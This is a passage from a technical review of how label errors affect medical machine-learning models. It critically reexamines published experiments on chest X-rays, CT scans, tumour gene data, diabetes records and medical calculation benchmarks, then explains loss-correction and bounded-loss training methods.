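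On the CT-confirmed X-rays, 2% is the lowest flip rate with a P value below 0.05. But most of the drop in AUC had already appeared at 1%, and the drop was smaller at 32% than at 16%. Neither result fits harm that grows steadily with the flip rate. Under the theory for symmetric noise, flipping 1% of the labels should do about as much harm as removing 4% of the data. The training set had at most 12,500 images, so at most 125 labels were wrong at the 1% rate. Those labels alone seem unlikely to have lowered the AUC by 0.08.

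Chance differences between training runs more likely explain much of the early drop. A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so two runs on identical labels can end with different AUCs. Jang and colleagues trained for only 20 epochs, which they say was sometimes too short for accuracy to level off. They also call for repeated training in future work, which suggests that they ran each flip rate once. Every loss in a column is measured against the same run without flips, so if that run happened to go well, all the losses look too large. On ChestX-ray14, the network trained with 4% of its labels flipped had an AUC 0.041 higher than the one trained without flips. Random errors are unlikely to have helped it, so the gap gives an idea of how much chance can matter.

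The P values are also doubtful. The test set of CT-confirmed X-rays had 1,413 normal and 1,878 abnormal images. For a test set of that size, the formula that Jang and colleagues used gives a standard error of at most about 0.014 for the difference between two AUCs. A loss of 0.080 is more than five times that, so its P value should be far below 0.001, not 0.08 as printed. The printed values would fit a test set of a few hundred images. In the CheXpert column, a loss of 0.048 has a P value of 0.86 while a smaller loss of 0.028 has a P value below 0.001, and they can't both be right for the same test set.

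With the correct standard error, the drop at 1% would also be significant, and there would be no threshold at 2%. This would not prove that the flips caused the drop, because the standard error accounts only for the choice of test images, not for differences between training runs.

### Why the public collections looked robust

Jang and colleagues argue that the public collections seemed to tolerate flipped labels because their labels were already poor. To check the labels, they asked three doctors who were not radiologists to classify 100 images from each collection as normal or abnormal. The doctors agreed with 65% to 84% of the ChestX-ray14 labels and 61% to 77% of the CheXpert labels. A radiologist read 200 images from each collection twice, agreeing with 67.5% of the ChestX-ray14 labels on the first reading and 65% on the second, and with 81% and 77% of the CheXpert labels.

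Some of these disagreements may be the readers' own mistakes. In the doctors' CheXpert sample, 85 of the 100 images had an abnormal label, so answering "abnormal" every time would have matched 85% of the labels, more than any of the three doctors did. The paper also reports that the radiologist's two readings of the CheXpert images matched only 56% of the time, and suggests blurry images as the reason. That figure is too low to be correct, because the two readings differed from the labels on 38 and 46 of the 200 images. They could therefore differ from each other on at most 84 images, so they matched at least 58% of the time.

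Existing errors in the training labels would not by themselves make the curve flat, because added flips weaken the signal by the same factor whether the original labels were good or poor. But errors in the test labels can hide a loss. If 30% of the recorded labels in each class are wrong at random, a true drop of 0.10 in AUC appears as a drop of only 0.04.

Even this correction leaves most of the difference unexplained. At a flip rate of 16%, it would raise the loss in AUC from 0.014 to 0.035 on ChestX-ray14 and from 0.022 to 0.055 on CheXpert, both still far below the 0.197 on the CT-confirmed X-rays. The networks trained on public data also started from a lower AUC, which left less room for it to fall. Jang and colleagues say that their network could not learn ChestX-ray14 properly.

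The losses at 16% and 32% on the CT-confirmed X-rays are large enough that label noise probably caused much of them, but the experiment does not show that harm begins at 2% or any other particular rate. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Samala and colleagues, in which wrong labels in 10% of the training data greatly increased a network's generalisation error, though the review does not give the size of the increase. Wei and colleagues conclude from such studies that label noise matters most when datasets are fairly small, but dataset size is a poor guide on its own.

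### The same X-rays with different starting models

Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, tested whether the harm depends on what a network has learned before it sees any X-rays. They used VinDr-CXR, a collection of 15,000 training images and 3,000 test images from two Vietnamese hospitals. Three radiologists had labelled each image independently.

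The researchers compared three versions of one network design. One had been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and the other two, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, on much larger sets of unlabelled images. To imitate the errors of report-reading software, the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of the positive labels for each of ten findings, and negative labels at a quarter of that rate.

| Starting model | AUC with clean labels | AUC at 40% | Average precision at 40% |
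|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.807 | 0.334 |
| DINOv2 | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.370 |
| DINOv3 | 0.903 | 0.779 | 0.290 |

DINOv3 was the best network on clean labels but the worst at the highest noise level. Its average precision fell from 0.483 to 0.290, and nearly half of its loss in AUC occurred by the 10% noise level, where its AUC was 0.847.

For rare findings, that level corrupts a large share of the positive labels. If a finding is present in 750 of the 15,000 training images, flipping 10% of the positive labels removes 75 of them, and flipping 2.5% of the negative labels adds 356 false ones. This makes only 2.9% of all labels wrong, but 35% of the resulting positive labels. At the 40% level, 11.5% of all labels and 76% of the positive ones would be wrong. This is better evidence than the Korean experiment provides that an overall flip rate of a few per cent can do real harm, because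 it shows how the harm could arise.

With enough data, such noise would not change the ranking of patients, even at the 40% level, where the two error rates add up to only 50%. The loss may have occurred because the networks had too few examples of each finding or because they memorised wrong labels. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set no VinDr-CXR images aside for validation, so they could not use them to decide when to stop training.

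How much the starting model matters is uncertain. The published margins of error reflect only the choice of test images. DINOv3's AUC hardly changed between 10% and 20% before dropping by 0.057 at 30%, and this unevenness may be partly chance. More than two fifths of the difference between the two models' average losses also comes from atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, for which DINOv3 lost 0.339 in AUC and the ImageNet version only 0.012. DINOv3's larger average loss still contradicts any general rule that better pre-training protects against label noise, although the pre-trained classifier in Khan and Misri's experiment on text messages tolerated flips better than a simpler model.

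### Random flips and uncertain labels in CT scans

Different changes to the labels can have very different effects on the same model. *GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for CT and MRI scans that learns from radiology reports. A language model reads each report and labels each finding on a list as present, absent or uncertain. "Uncertain" also covers findings the report does not mention, and training normally ignores uncertain labels.

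The researchers corrupted the labels by flipping them at random or by turning uncertain labels into definite ones. The table shows the AUC after the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the labels from the scans. In the last two columns, the percentage refers to the uncertain labels only.

| Labels changed | Random flips | Uncertain changed to absent | Uncertain changed to present |
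|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| 20% | 0.795 | 0.846 | 0.780 |
| 40% | 0.529 | 0.838 | 0.765 |
| 100% | 0.135 | 0.828 | 0.785 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the network did little better than guessing. That rate is below the tipping point, but it raises the amount of data needed about 25-fold. When every label was reversed, the network learned the same distinctions with the labels swapped, and its AUC was 0.135, close to 1 minus the original AUC of 0.856.

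Li and colleagues conclude that their model tolerates the kind of uncertainty found in reports better than arbitrary relabelling. This is true at high rates, but the comparison is uneven because random flips replace correct labels with wrong ones, while changing uncertain labels leaves every definite label intact and adds labels where training would have used none. Rolnick and colleagues had already found, in experiments with photographs, that adding wrong labels does less damage than losing correct ones.

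The direction of the change also matters. Marking 20% of the uncertain findings as present did slightly more harm than flipping 20% of the labels at random. Marking them as absent did little harm, probably because a finding that a report leaves out is usually absent. That assumption would be less safe for enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR, where the reports in one audit left out most of them.

In a second stage of training, the model learns to match scans with the text of their reports. After this stage, the AUC varied much less with the rate of label flips. It fell from 0.835 with the original labels to 0.775 at 40% random flips and 0.767 at 60%, then rose to 0.826 when all labels were reversed. The recovery makes sense if the network learns to tell findings apart in the first stage and then learns their correct names from the reports. Li and colleagues' model could therefore perform well in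 the end even after noise had ruined its first-stage predictions, but a model trained only on labels lacks this second source of information.

### Tumour types from gene activity

Of these experiments, the one with the smallest dataset showed the least change in performance as label errors increased. In *CanID*, Putnam, Gout and colleagues (2025) built two classifiers that identify childhood cancers from the activity of about 17,000 genes. One learned to distinguish 13 types of solid tumour from 456 samples, and the other 38 subtypes of blood cancer from 1,313. They shuffled the labels of 5% to 50% of the training samples and trained each classifier ten times at each level.

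Accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value with up to 30% of the labels shuffled for solid tumours and up to 20% for blood cancers. Beyond that, it fell sharply. The true flip rates were a little lower, because shuffling gives some samples the same label they already had. For the solid tumours, this would happen to about one shuffled label in ten.

Accuracy also does not capture some of the harm, because the classifiers give no answer when their confidence is low and accuracy counts only the answers they give. Without added noise, the solid-tumour classifier gave no answer for six of 181 samples in one test set and none of 451 in another. With added noise, it gave no answer for about 10% of samples. A missing answer is safer than a wrong one, but the patient still needs another test.

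Classifying solid tumours is fairly easy, because they come from different tissues with distinct gene activity. The researchers also compressed the 17,000 gene measurements into 69 features without using the labels, so wrong labels could not distort the features. The blood cancers resemble one another much more closely. Both classifiers had about 35 training samples per type, so the difference in tolerance probably comes from the difficulty of the task rather than the amount of data per type.

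The overall flip rate can still be misleading for a rare tumour type. The training set contained only 11 samples of rhabdoid tumour, an aggressive childhood cancer. How well the classifier recognised this type depended on how many of those 11 samples were mislabelled, and the overall flip rate had no detectable effect beyond that. The classifier tolerated errors in about 30% of them, or three samples. Four errors would exceed that limit while affecting less than 1% of the training set.

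The original data may contain a real error of this kind. One test sample was labelled "rhabdoid tumour", but the classifier identified it with 97% confidence as a neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells. The tumour's genome contained more than 50 copies of MYCN, a gene that drives neuroblastoma, and lacked the mutations typical of rhabdoid tumours. This prediction counts as a mistake in the published accuracy.

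### Which patients the errors affect

Average accuracy does not show which patients receive wrong predictions. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (2025), Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues studied this with five clinical datasets. They treated the original labels as true and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative, leaving the negative labels unchanged. They then trained logistic regression models and neural networks with and without a standard correction based on the known flip rates.

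The table gives the error rates of the logistic regression models, measured against the original labels. Each cell shows the error without the correction, then with it.

| Dataset | Patients | 5% of positives flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, eICU database | 3,456 | 24.4% / 23.5% | 27.1% / 24.6% | 41.0% / 24.3% |
| Shock, MIMIC database | 15,254 | 20.8% / 20.2% | 25.0% / 20.3% | 34.9% / 20.1% |
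| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 31.7% / 30.8% | 33.7% / 30.8% | 43.0% / 31.1% |
| Mortality | 20,334 | 19.5% / 19.0% | 23.2% / 19.1% | 33.2% / 19.4% |
| SUPPORT, seriously ill adults | 9,696 | 33.1% / 33.7% | 36.7% / 33.7% | 44.2% / 33.9% |

Without the correction, the curves are steep even for the lung cancer data, which have more than 60,000 patients, probably because missed cases shift the cut-off. When 40% of positive patients are labelled negative, a cut-off of 0.5 acts like one of 0.83 however much data there is, and the model misses many patients. The uncorrected models might have lost little or no AUC, since this kind of noise preserves the order of patients. The correction worked well here because the datasets had thousands of patients and at most 114 features.

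The correction cannot reveal which negative labels are wrong, so a hospital that checks its model against the recorded labels will misjudge some predictions. Nagaraj and colleagues call a prediction regretful if it looks right but is wrong, or looks wrong but is right. With two classes, this happens exactly when the patient's label is wrong. About half the patients in each dataset were positive, so flipping 40% of the positives made about 20% of predictions regretful, whichever model the researchers used. The correction could not have lowered this share, which depends only on how many labels are wrong, so the share does not measure the quality of the correction.

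A more useful measure is how often a prediction that matches the recorded label is wrong, which the researchers call overreliance. For lung cancer with 40% of positives flipped, they report 23.4% and describe it as a share of all patients. The other numbers in their table imply that it is a share of the predictions that matched the recorded label, and that about 16% of all patients were affected. These patients had the disease but were recorded as not having it, and the model also predicted that they did not. With the correction, the reported figure fell to 11.3%.

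Nagaraj and colleagues also say that even when only 5% of positive labels were flipped, more than half of all patients were subject to a "lottery of mistakes". That figure counts every patient with a negative label, because any of those labels could be wrong, though only about 5% of them were. It does not mean that half of the predictions would change if the errors had fallen on other patients.

The researchers find the predictions most at risk by guessing which labels are wrong, reversing them, training a new model and repeating the process many times. A patient gets a high "ambiguity" score if these models often disagree with the restored labels. On the MIMIC shock data with 20% of positive labels flipped, the researchers withheld the model's predictions for 40% of patients. Choosing those patients by ambiguity lowered the error among the rest by 6.6% compared with choosing them by the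 model's confidence. The method requires a good estimate of how often each kind of error occurs, which most hospitals do not have.

### What goes with a steep or a flat curve

The structure of the noise has the clearest influence on how much harm it does. In the CT experiment, the researchers changed only the labels. Randomly flipping 40% of them nearly destroyed the first-stage predictions, while marking 40% of uncertain findings as absent lowered AUC by less than 0.02. Errors in a rare class do especially large harm for their number, as happened with the rhabdoid tumours. For such a class, the share of its own labels that are wrong is a better guide to the harm than the overall flip rate.

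The starting model can also change the curve. Three versions of one network lost between 0.056 and 0.124 in AUC on the same X-rays with the same noise. The evidence that task difficulty matters is more indirect. A classifier for blood cancers tolerated less noise than one for solid tumours with the same number of samples per type, but the two also differed in their number of types and features.

None of these experiments varied dataset size alone, but comparing them suggests that size matters only relative to what the task requires. A few hundred samples were enough to distinguish solid tumours with 30% of the labels shuffled, while a CT model trained on a far larger collection failed at 40%. The small Korean dataset may have had a steep curve partly because training a network from scratch on large, detailed images required nearly all of its data.

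The measure and the cut-off can also affect how steep a curve looks. The lung cancer model's error rate rose by 11 percentage points, but a correction brought it almost back to its original level. The tumour classifier's accuracy looked stable partly because it made fewer predictions. Only Putnam and colleagues report repeated training runs at each flip rate, so it is uncertain where the other curves start to fall.

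## Studies that replace real clinical labels with corrected ones

Experiments that flip labels artificially may not show how a hospital's own labeling errors affect a model. To measure that effect, researchers need two sets of labels for the same patients, one from the records and one more reliable. They train the same kind of model on each set and score both models on the reliable labels. If nothing else differs, the gap between the scores is the harm done by the errors in the records. Scoring one of the models on the recorded labels as well shows how much errors in the test set distort its measured performance.

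Reliable labels are expensive to produce. Each study also covers only the errors in one dataset, so it can't show how the harm would change at other error rates.

### Gestational diabetes in Dublin

Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, compared two databases that recorded gestational diabetes at the Coombe, a maternity hospital in Dublin. The first was the hospital's electronic records, which covered 37,651 pregnancies from 2018 to 2022. Staff entered the diagnosis there by choosing it from a drop-down menu. The second was a list kept by the hospital's diabetes team, who added each woman once the laboratory had confirmed the diagnosis with a glucose tolerance test.

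| | On the diabetes team's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as having gestational diabetes | 3,388 | 771 |
| Not recorded as having it | 564 | 32,928 |

If the team's list is right, the records missed 14.3% of the cases and wrongly labelled 2.3% of the other women as cases. Overall, 3.5% of the labels were wrong, but the error rate among positive labels was 18.5%.

The researchers trained four types of model to predict the diagnosis from 79 features available at the first visit, around week 12. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, and excluded data from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted screening. The table shows results on the validated test labels. The explainable boosting machine is a form of boosting designed to be easy to interpret.

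| Model | AUC, trained on recorded labels | AUC, trained on validated labels | Average precision, recorded | Average precision, validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.451 | 0.450 |
| Random forest | 0.797 | 0.801 | 0.418 | 0.419 |
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.456 | 0.450 |

The choice of training labels made almost no difference, but errors in the test labels mattered more. When the researchers used the recorded labels to test the logistic regression trained on validated labels, its average precision fell from 0.450 to 0.395, although its AUC fell only to 0.814.

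The study is also a chapter of Germaine's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Predicting Gestational Diabetes Mellitus from Routinely-Collected Data in Electronic Health Records*. The chapter ends with the statement that training on validated labels made a clear difference to accuracy, which contradicts its own results.

### The women missing from the test set

The researchers produced the validated labels by discarding the record of every woman about whom the two databases disagreed, not by correcting her label. For everyone who remained, the recorded and validated labels were identical. The two training sets can therefore differ only in whether they include the disputed women, and the validated test set contains none of them. If training on the recorded labels had caused a model to make errors on these women in particular, this test could not have revealed it.

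The recorded test labels must include the disputed women, since otherwise they would be the same as the validated ones. This makes it possible to work out what kind of women they were. If the errors were random within each class, the formula for test errors would apply, with 18.5% of recorded positives and 1.7% of recorded negatives being wrong:

0.5 + (1 − 0.185 − 0.017) × (0.817 − 0.5) ≈ 0.75.

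Leaving out 2020 raises this to about 0.76, still far below the measured 0.814. There are too few missed cases among the recorded negatives to explain the difference, so the main reason must be the women whose recorded diagnosis was not on the team's list. For the AUC to reach 0.814, the model must have ranked these women above healthy ones roughly 78% to 90% of the time, however it ranked the missed cases. The figure would be 50% if the errors were random, and it is 82% for confirmed cases, so the model scored women with an unconfirmed diagnosis much like real cases.

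Staff may have tended to record the diagnosis by mistake in women with obvious risk factors, such as a high body weight. Alternatively, many of these women may have had gestational diabetes but been missing from the team's list, which staff maintained by hand. The figures for 2020 offer some support for the second explanation. Irish hospitals replaced the two-hour glucose test with shorter ones during the pandemic, and only 70% of that year's recorded diagnoses appeared on the team's list, compared with 84% in the other years. If the list often missed real cases, the records were more accurate than they seem, and the researchers discarded some correct labels.

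In either case, the disputed positive labels would have done little to change a model's ranking, because they mostly matched what it would have predicted without them. The fall in average precision suggests that these women only partly resembled real cases. They may rank above most healthy women but seldom at the very top of the list, where average precision is most sensitive. Missed cases that rank near the top would also lower it, because they count as false alarms.

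Both databases probably contain some of the same errors. According to Germaine, the hospital tests only 50% to 60% of pregnant women, and earlier Irish research suggests that up to 16% of cases go undiagnosed as a result. At 16%, about 600 of the 24,400 women with a validated negative label would have the disease. If staff mainly test women with known risk factors, the undiagnosed women have few of these factors, and a model that relies on them will appear more accurate than it is.

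### Flips added to the Dublin records

Germaine and colleagues also added random errors to the validated labels. They trained 100 models on various combinations of error rates, flipping from 0% to 90% of the positive training labels and the same range of the negative ones. AUC and average precision declined gradually, and false positive labels did more harm than false negative ones.

Prevalence accounts for much of that difference. Only about 12% of the women had gestational diabetes, so after 10% of the negative labels are flipped, 43% of all positive labels are wrong. Flipping 10% of the positive labels instead makes only 1.3% of all negative labels wrong.

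When the researchers added false positives to the test labels instead, AUC fell steadily, but average precision fell at first and then rose. The rise does not mean that the model did better. With 90% of the negative labels flipped, about 91% of the test set is labeled positive, so even a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.91.

The researchers conclude that errors had no noticeable effect on training when they were limited to a small percentage of the dataset, such as less than 5%. This fits their data but is a poor general rule. In the Vietnamese chest X-ray experiment, the lowest noise level probably corrupted only about 3% of the labels for a typical rare finding, yet one network's AUC fell by 0.056.

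### Medical calculations

Correcting the labels made a large difference for a language model trained to calculate medical scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, studied MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions. Each asks for one of 55 scores or measurements, such as a patient's risk of stroke, based on a written case description. Its developers had used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, then calculated the answers with scripts.

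Some answers were wrong because GPT-4 misread the description, apparently confusing haemoglobin with albumin in one case. Others came from faulty scripts, such as one that counted a value twice when calculating the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Some questions had no valid answer. One asked for a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

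To produce new labels, the researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each question, with web search and code execution but without the original answer. They generally accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed. This produced labels for 887 of the 1,047 test questions. For 286 of these, the new label differed from the original by more than 5% or marked the question as unanswerable. At least 27% of the 1,047 original labels were therefore probably wrong.

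Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the questions on which the original and new labels disagreed most. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 37 cases, and the original labels matched them in 10.

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions to measure the effect on training. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones.

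| Source of the test labels | Questions | Accuracy, trained on original labels | Accuracy, trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 887 | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| Physicians | 50 | 38.4% | 51.9% |

The larger test favours the new labels because Gemini produced both the training and the test answers. A model that learned Gemini's mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them. Unlike the original labels, the new ones also rewarded the model for recognising questions with no valid answer. These questions made up 7.4% of the test, so they could account for much of the gain of almost nine points.

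The physicians' labels avoid the bias towards Gemini, but the researchers chose the 50 questions for their large disagreements, so the results exaggerate the gap for the dataset as a whole. The published 95% interval for the gain, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is also too narrow. With only 50 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about seven points, so the interval can only reflect variation between stages of training. Both tests still favour the new labels, and the two copies differed only in the answers that earned rewards. Training on the new labels also raised scores on three related medical tests by about one point. The study is therefore good evidence that the original errors did harm, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

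### Colon slides labelled from reports

Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2022), in *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data*, trained networks on 3,769 microscope slides of colon tissue from hospitals in Italy and the Netherlands. Each slide could have any of five labels: cancer, high-grade or low-grade dysplasia (abnormal cells that may become cancer), a usually harmless kind of polyp, or normal tissue. One network learned from labels that software extracted from the pathologists' reports, and the other from labels that experts assigned after reading the same reports.

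The software got at least one label wrong for 25% of the Italian slides and 15% of the Dutch ones. Each slide had five labels, and about 7% of all the Italian labels and 5% of the Dutch ones were wrong. On 650 other slides, the network trained on the software's labels had an accuracy of 0.908 and the one trained on the experts' labels had 0.912, a difference that was not statistically significant. High accuracy is easy to reach here, since answering "no" to every label would score about 0.79, but the F1 scores were also close, at 0.769 and 0.779 respectively.

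The gap was wider on the slides that the software had mislabelled. On the Dutch slides, F1 was 0.571 with the software's labels and 0.627 with the experts' labels, a significant difference. These slides came from the data used to train and validate the networks, so memorised errors may explain part of the gap. But the result shows how a test on all patients can miss worse performance on the kinds of patients whose labels were wrong.

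This study measures only the effect of misreading reports. If a pathologist overlooked something on a slide, both sets of labels contain the same mistake.

### Correcting part of a dataset

Checking every label is often too expensive, so some studies correct only those that seem most likely to be wrong. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) used an algorithm to find suspect labels in images from a swallowed camera. Three clinicians re-examined the 100 most suspicious labels and judged 78 to be wrong. Training on corrected or filtered data raised accuracy only from 91.0% to 93.8%, but F1 rose from 53.7% to 71.6%. Filtering the test set as well greatly increased precision, perhaps partly because this removed difficult images.

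Human review does not always help. In *Taurus* (2026), a language model helped outline structures on CT scans, and reviewers corrected the outlines before other models were trained on them. On one collection of scans of the aorta, the body's main artery, the corrections improved results for 33 test images and worsened them for three. They brought no gain on another collection, in which 13 of the 78 training labels had the wrong orientation, an error the reviewers' editing tools could not fix.

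Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, studied 26,684 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14 that radiologists had re-read. The original labels recorded pneumonia in 808, but the radiologists found no sign of it in 441 of those. Of the labels used in the experiments, 12.6% were wrong. About three fifths of these errors came from the original labels, and the researchers added the rest at random.

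An algorithm that chose which labels to check needed a third as many re-readings as random checking to reach 90% correct labels. The experiment did not measure how much the corrections improved a diagnostic model. The study's gains in accuracy come from tests on everyday photographs, so they are not evidence about clinical errors.

### Improvements that wrong test labels hide

Errors in test labels can hide a model's improvement, because a model that avoids those errors is marked wrong. An early example is a study of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retinal specialists grade eye photographs separately, then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. A majority vote of their separate grades missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or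 worse disease identified by consensus.

The researchers then compared networks that received images at different resolutions. For detecting mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 on the adjudicated labels, but by only about 0.01 on the majority labels. The majority vote had called 80 of the 335 diseased images healthy and nine healthy ones diseased. If these errors had been random, they would have reduced the measured gain only from 0.032 to about 0.029, so random errors explain little of the difference between the two gains.

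The errors probably affected the images on which the network had improved. The earliest signs of the disease are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, which are easy for doctors to miss and hard for a network to detect at low resolution. When a network with sharper images correctly flagged such an eye, a wrong majority label made the correct answer count as a false alarm. The effect was less consistent for moderate or worse disease, where higher resolution alone brought a larger gain on the majority labels (0.026) than on the adjudicated ones (0.018).

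Krause and colleagues also conclude that a small set of adjudicated labels substantially improved their model. They used 3,737 such labels to choose the model's settings and about 1.6 million ordinary ones to train it. But the improved model also had more training images, higher resolution and a newer network design, and they report no version tuned on ordinary labels. The study therefore can't show how much the adjudicated labels contributed.

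Wrong test labels can make the worse of two models look better. Bernhardt and colleagues showed this with photographs in ten classes, using the same kind of noise in the training and test labels. One model used co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other. The other was first trained on unlabelled images and had deliberately weak protection against memorisation. In each case, 40% of the labels were wrong.

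| Noise and test labels | Co-teaching | Pre-trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise, true labels | 73.3% | 80.2% |
| Symmetric noise, noisy labels | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Feature-dependent noise, true labels | 69.9% | 65.8% |
| Feature-dependent noise, noisy labels | 45.9% | 46.5% |

Symmetric noise reduced co-teaching's lead over the pre-trained model from 6.8 points to 3.7, close to the 3.8 that theory predicts. Feature-dependent noise put the pre-trained model ahead, probably because it had learned some of the mistakes and repeating them counted as correct under the test labels. After the researchers re-labelled the most suspicious 20% of the test images, co-teaching led again, but by only 0.6 points.

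Ye and colleagues graded the same answers from four leading language models from February 2026 against both the original and corrected labels of MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark. Measured accuracy was 16 to 23 percentage points lower with the original labels.

### Why corrections helped some models more than others

The number of errors is part of the explanation. At least a quarter of the MedCalc-Bench test labels were probably wrong, compared with 3.5% of the Dublin labels and 5% to 7% of the colon slide labels. The pattern of errors probably mattered too. A faulty script makes the same mistake for every patient it applies to, so a model can learn the mistake as a rule. In Dublin, most of the disputed positive labels belonged to women who resembled real cases, and class-dependent errors would have preserved the order of patients anyway.

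Corrections also help less when a model has other ways to learn the right pattern. Bernhardt and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 photographs with 30% of the labels wrong, then simulated re-labelling about a third of the images. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 70.9% for a network trained from scratch, but only from 78.7% to 80.3% for one first trained on unlabelled images. The Dublin models could average out scattered errors because they had about 19,000 training records and only 79 features.

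Finally, a study can detect a gain only if its test includes the patients whom the corrections affect and labels them correctly. The Dublin test left these patients out, and the main test of colon slides mixed them with many others. Even expert labels may not be accurate enough. According to *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026), experts who classify sleep stages from brain activity agree with each other only 72% to 82% of the time. If one expert's labels serve as the reference, a model's correct answers will be scored as errors wherever that expert was wrong.

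## Robust training methods: how they work and how they fare on medical data

Correcting labels takes expert time, so many researchers change the training procedure instead. Robust training methods start from the recorded labels and try to limit the influence of the wrong ones. Researchers developed most of these methods on everyday photographs with artificial label errors, and each relies on an assumption that clinical records may not meet.

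### Loss correction

During training, a network adjusts its parameters to lower a penalty, or loss, usually cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to correct this penalty with the transition matrix. Suppose a hospital's records miss 30% of ill patients and label 5% of healthy ones as ill, and the network gives a patient a 60% probability of illness.

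If a network predicts a 60% chance that a patient is ill, and 70% of ill patients and 5% of healthy patients are labelled "ill", forward correction converts the prediction into the probability of an "ill" label, 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.44. It then compares that probability with the recorded label. If 44% of similar patients have an "ill" label, the network can keep predicting 60%. Ordinary training would pull the prediction down to 44%, below the usual cut-off.

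Backward correction changes the penalties instead. For a predicted 60% chance of illness, cross-entropy is 0.51 if the label is "ill" and 0.92 if it is "healthy". Multiplying them by the inverse of the transition matrix gives 0.32 and 0.95. A truly ill patient is labeled "ill" 70% of the time and "healthy" 30% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.51, the same as cross-entropy gives with a correct label.

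These corrected penalties can be negative. If the network gives a patient labelled "ill" a 99% probability of illness, the penalty is −2.1, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%. A flexible network can therefore lower its total penalty by pushing the probability of every recorded label towards 100%, even when the label is wrong. *SIGUA* (2018) identifies this as a cause of overfitting.

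Forward correction has no negative penalties and did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't prevent memorisation either. For a patient labelled "ill", the penalty is lowest when the network predicts illness with certainty, even if the patient is well. As Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, a network large enough to fit each patient separately will therefore learn the same predictions with or without the correction. The correction helps only while the network has to give similar patients similar predictions.

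Both versions also need the transition matrix, which hospitals rarely know. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the noisy labels, assuming that each class has at least one "perfect example", whose features leave no doubt about the true class. In the hospital above, a network trained on the recorded labels should give a patient who is certainly ill a 70% probability of an "ill" label. Subtracting this highest prediction from 100% would then give the correct share of missed cases, 30%. But if the clearest patients have only an 80% probability of illness, the highest prediction will be 57%, and the estimated share will be 43%. Patrini and colleagues call this estimator the bottleneck of their method.

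One badly estimated prediction can spoil the whole matrix. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* proposes averaging the recorded labels over a group of examples that most clearly belong to each class. In its experiments, the error of this estimate kept shrinking as the data grew, while that of the perfect-example estimate levelled off. Rare classes remain difficult because they have few clear examples to average.

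Neither estimator handles errors that differ between patients. If doctors miss 10% of ill men and 30% of ill women, a single matrix for equal numbers of both will use a miss rate of 20%, which corrects too much for men and too little for women.

### Bounded losses

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few labels that the network finds very improbable can dominate training. Zhang and Sabuncu replace it with generalised cross-entropy,

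(1 − p^q) / q,

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. The penalty can never exceed 1/q.

The table compares the two penalties for q = 0.7. The "push" is how strongly an example raises the network's score for the recorded label in one training step. It equals 1 − p for cross-entropy and p^q × (1 − p) for the generalised version.

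| Probability given to the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Push from cross-entropy | Push from generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

With the generalised penalty, a label that the network gives a probability of 1% has about one twenty-fifth of its former influence. This helps if the label is wrong, but if it is the correct label for a patient with an unusual disease, the network will be slow to learn from it.

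At q = 1, symmetric noise below the tipping point provably leaves the best classifier unchanged. For any prediction, the penalties for the c possible labels add up to c − 1, so flips spread evenly over the wrong classes shrink the differences in average penalty between classifiers without changing their ranking. But training becomes very slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a network trained on clean labels with this penalty reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data. With cross-entropy, the same network reached 39.9% after seven passes. Values of q between the two extremes weaken the guarantee but speed up learning.

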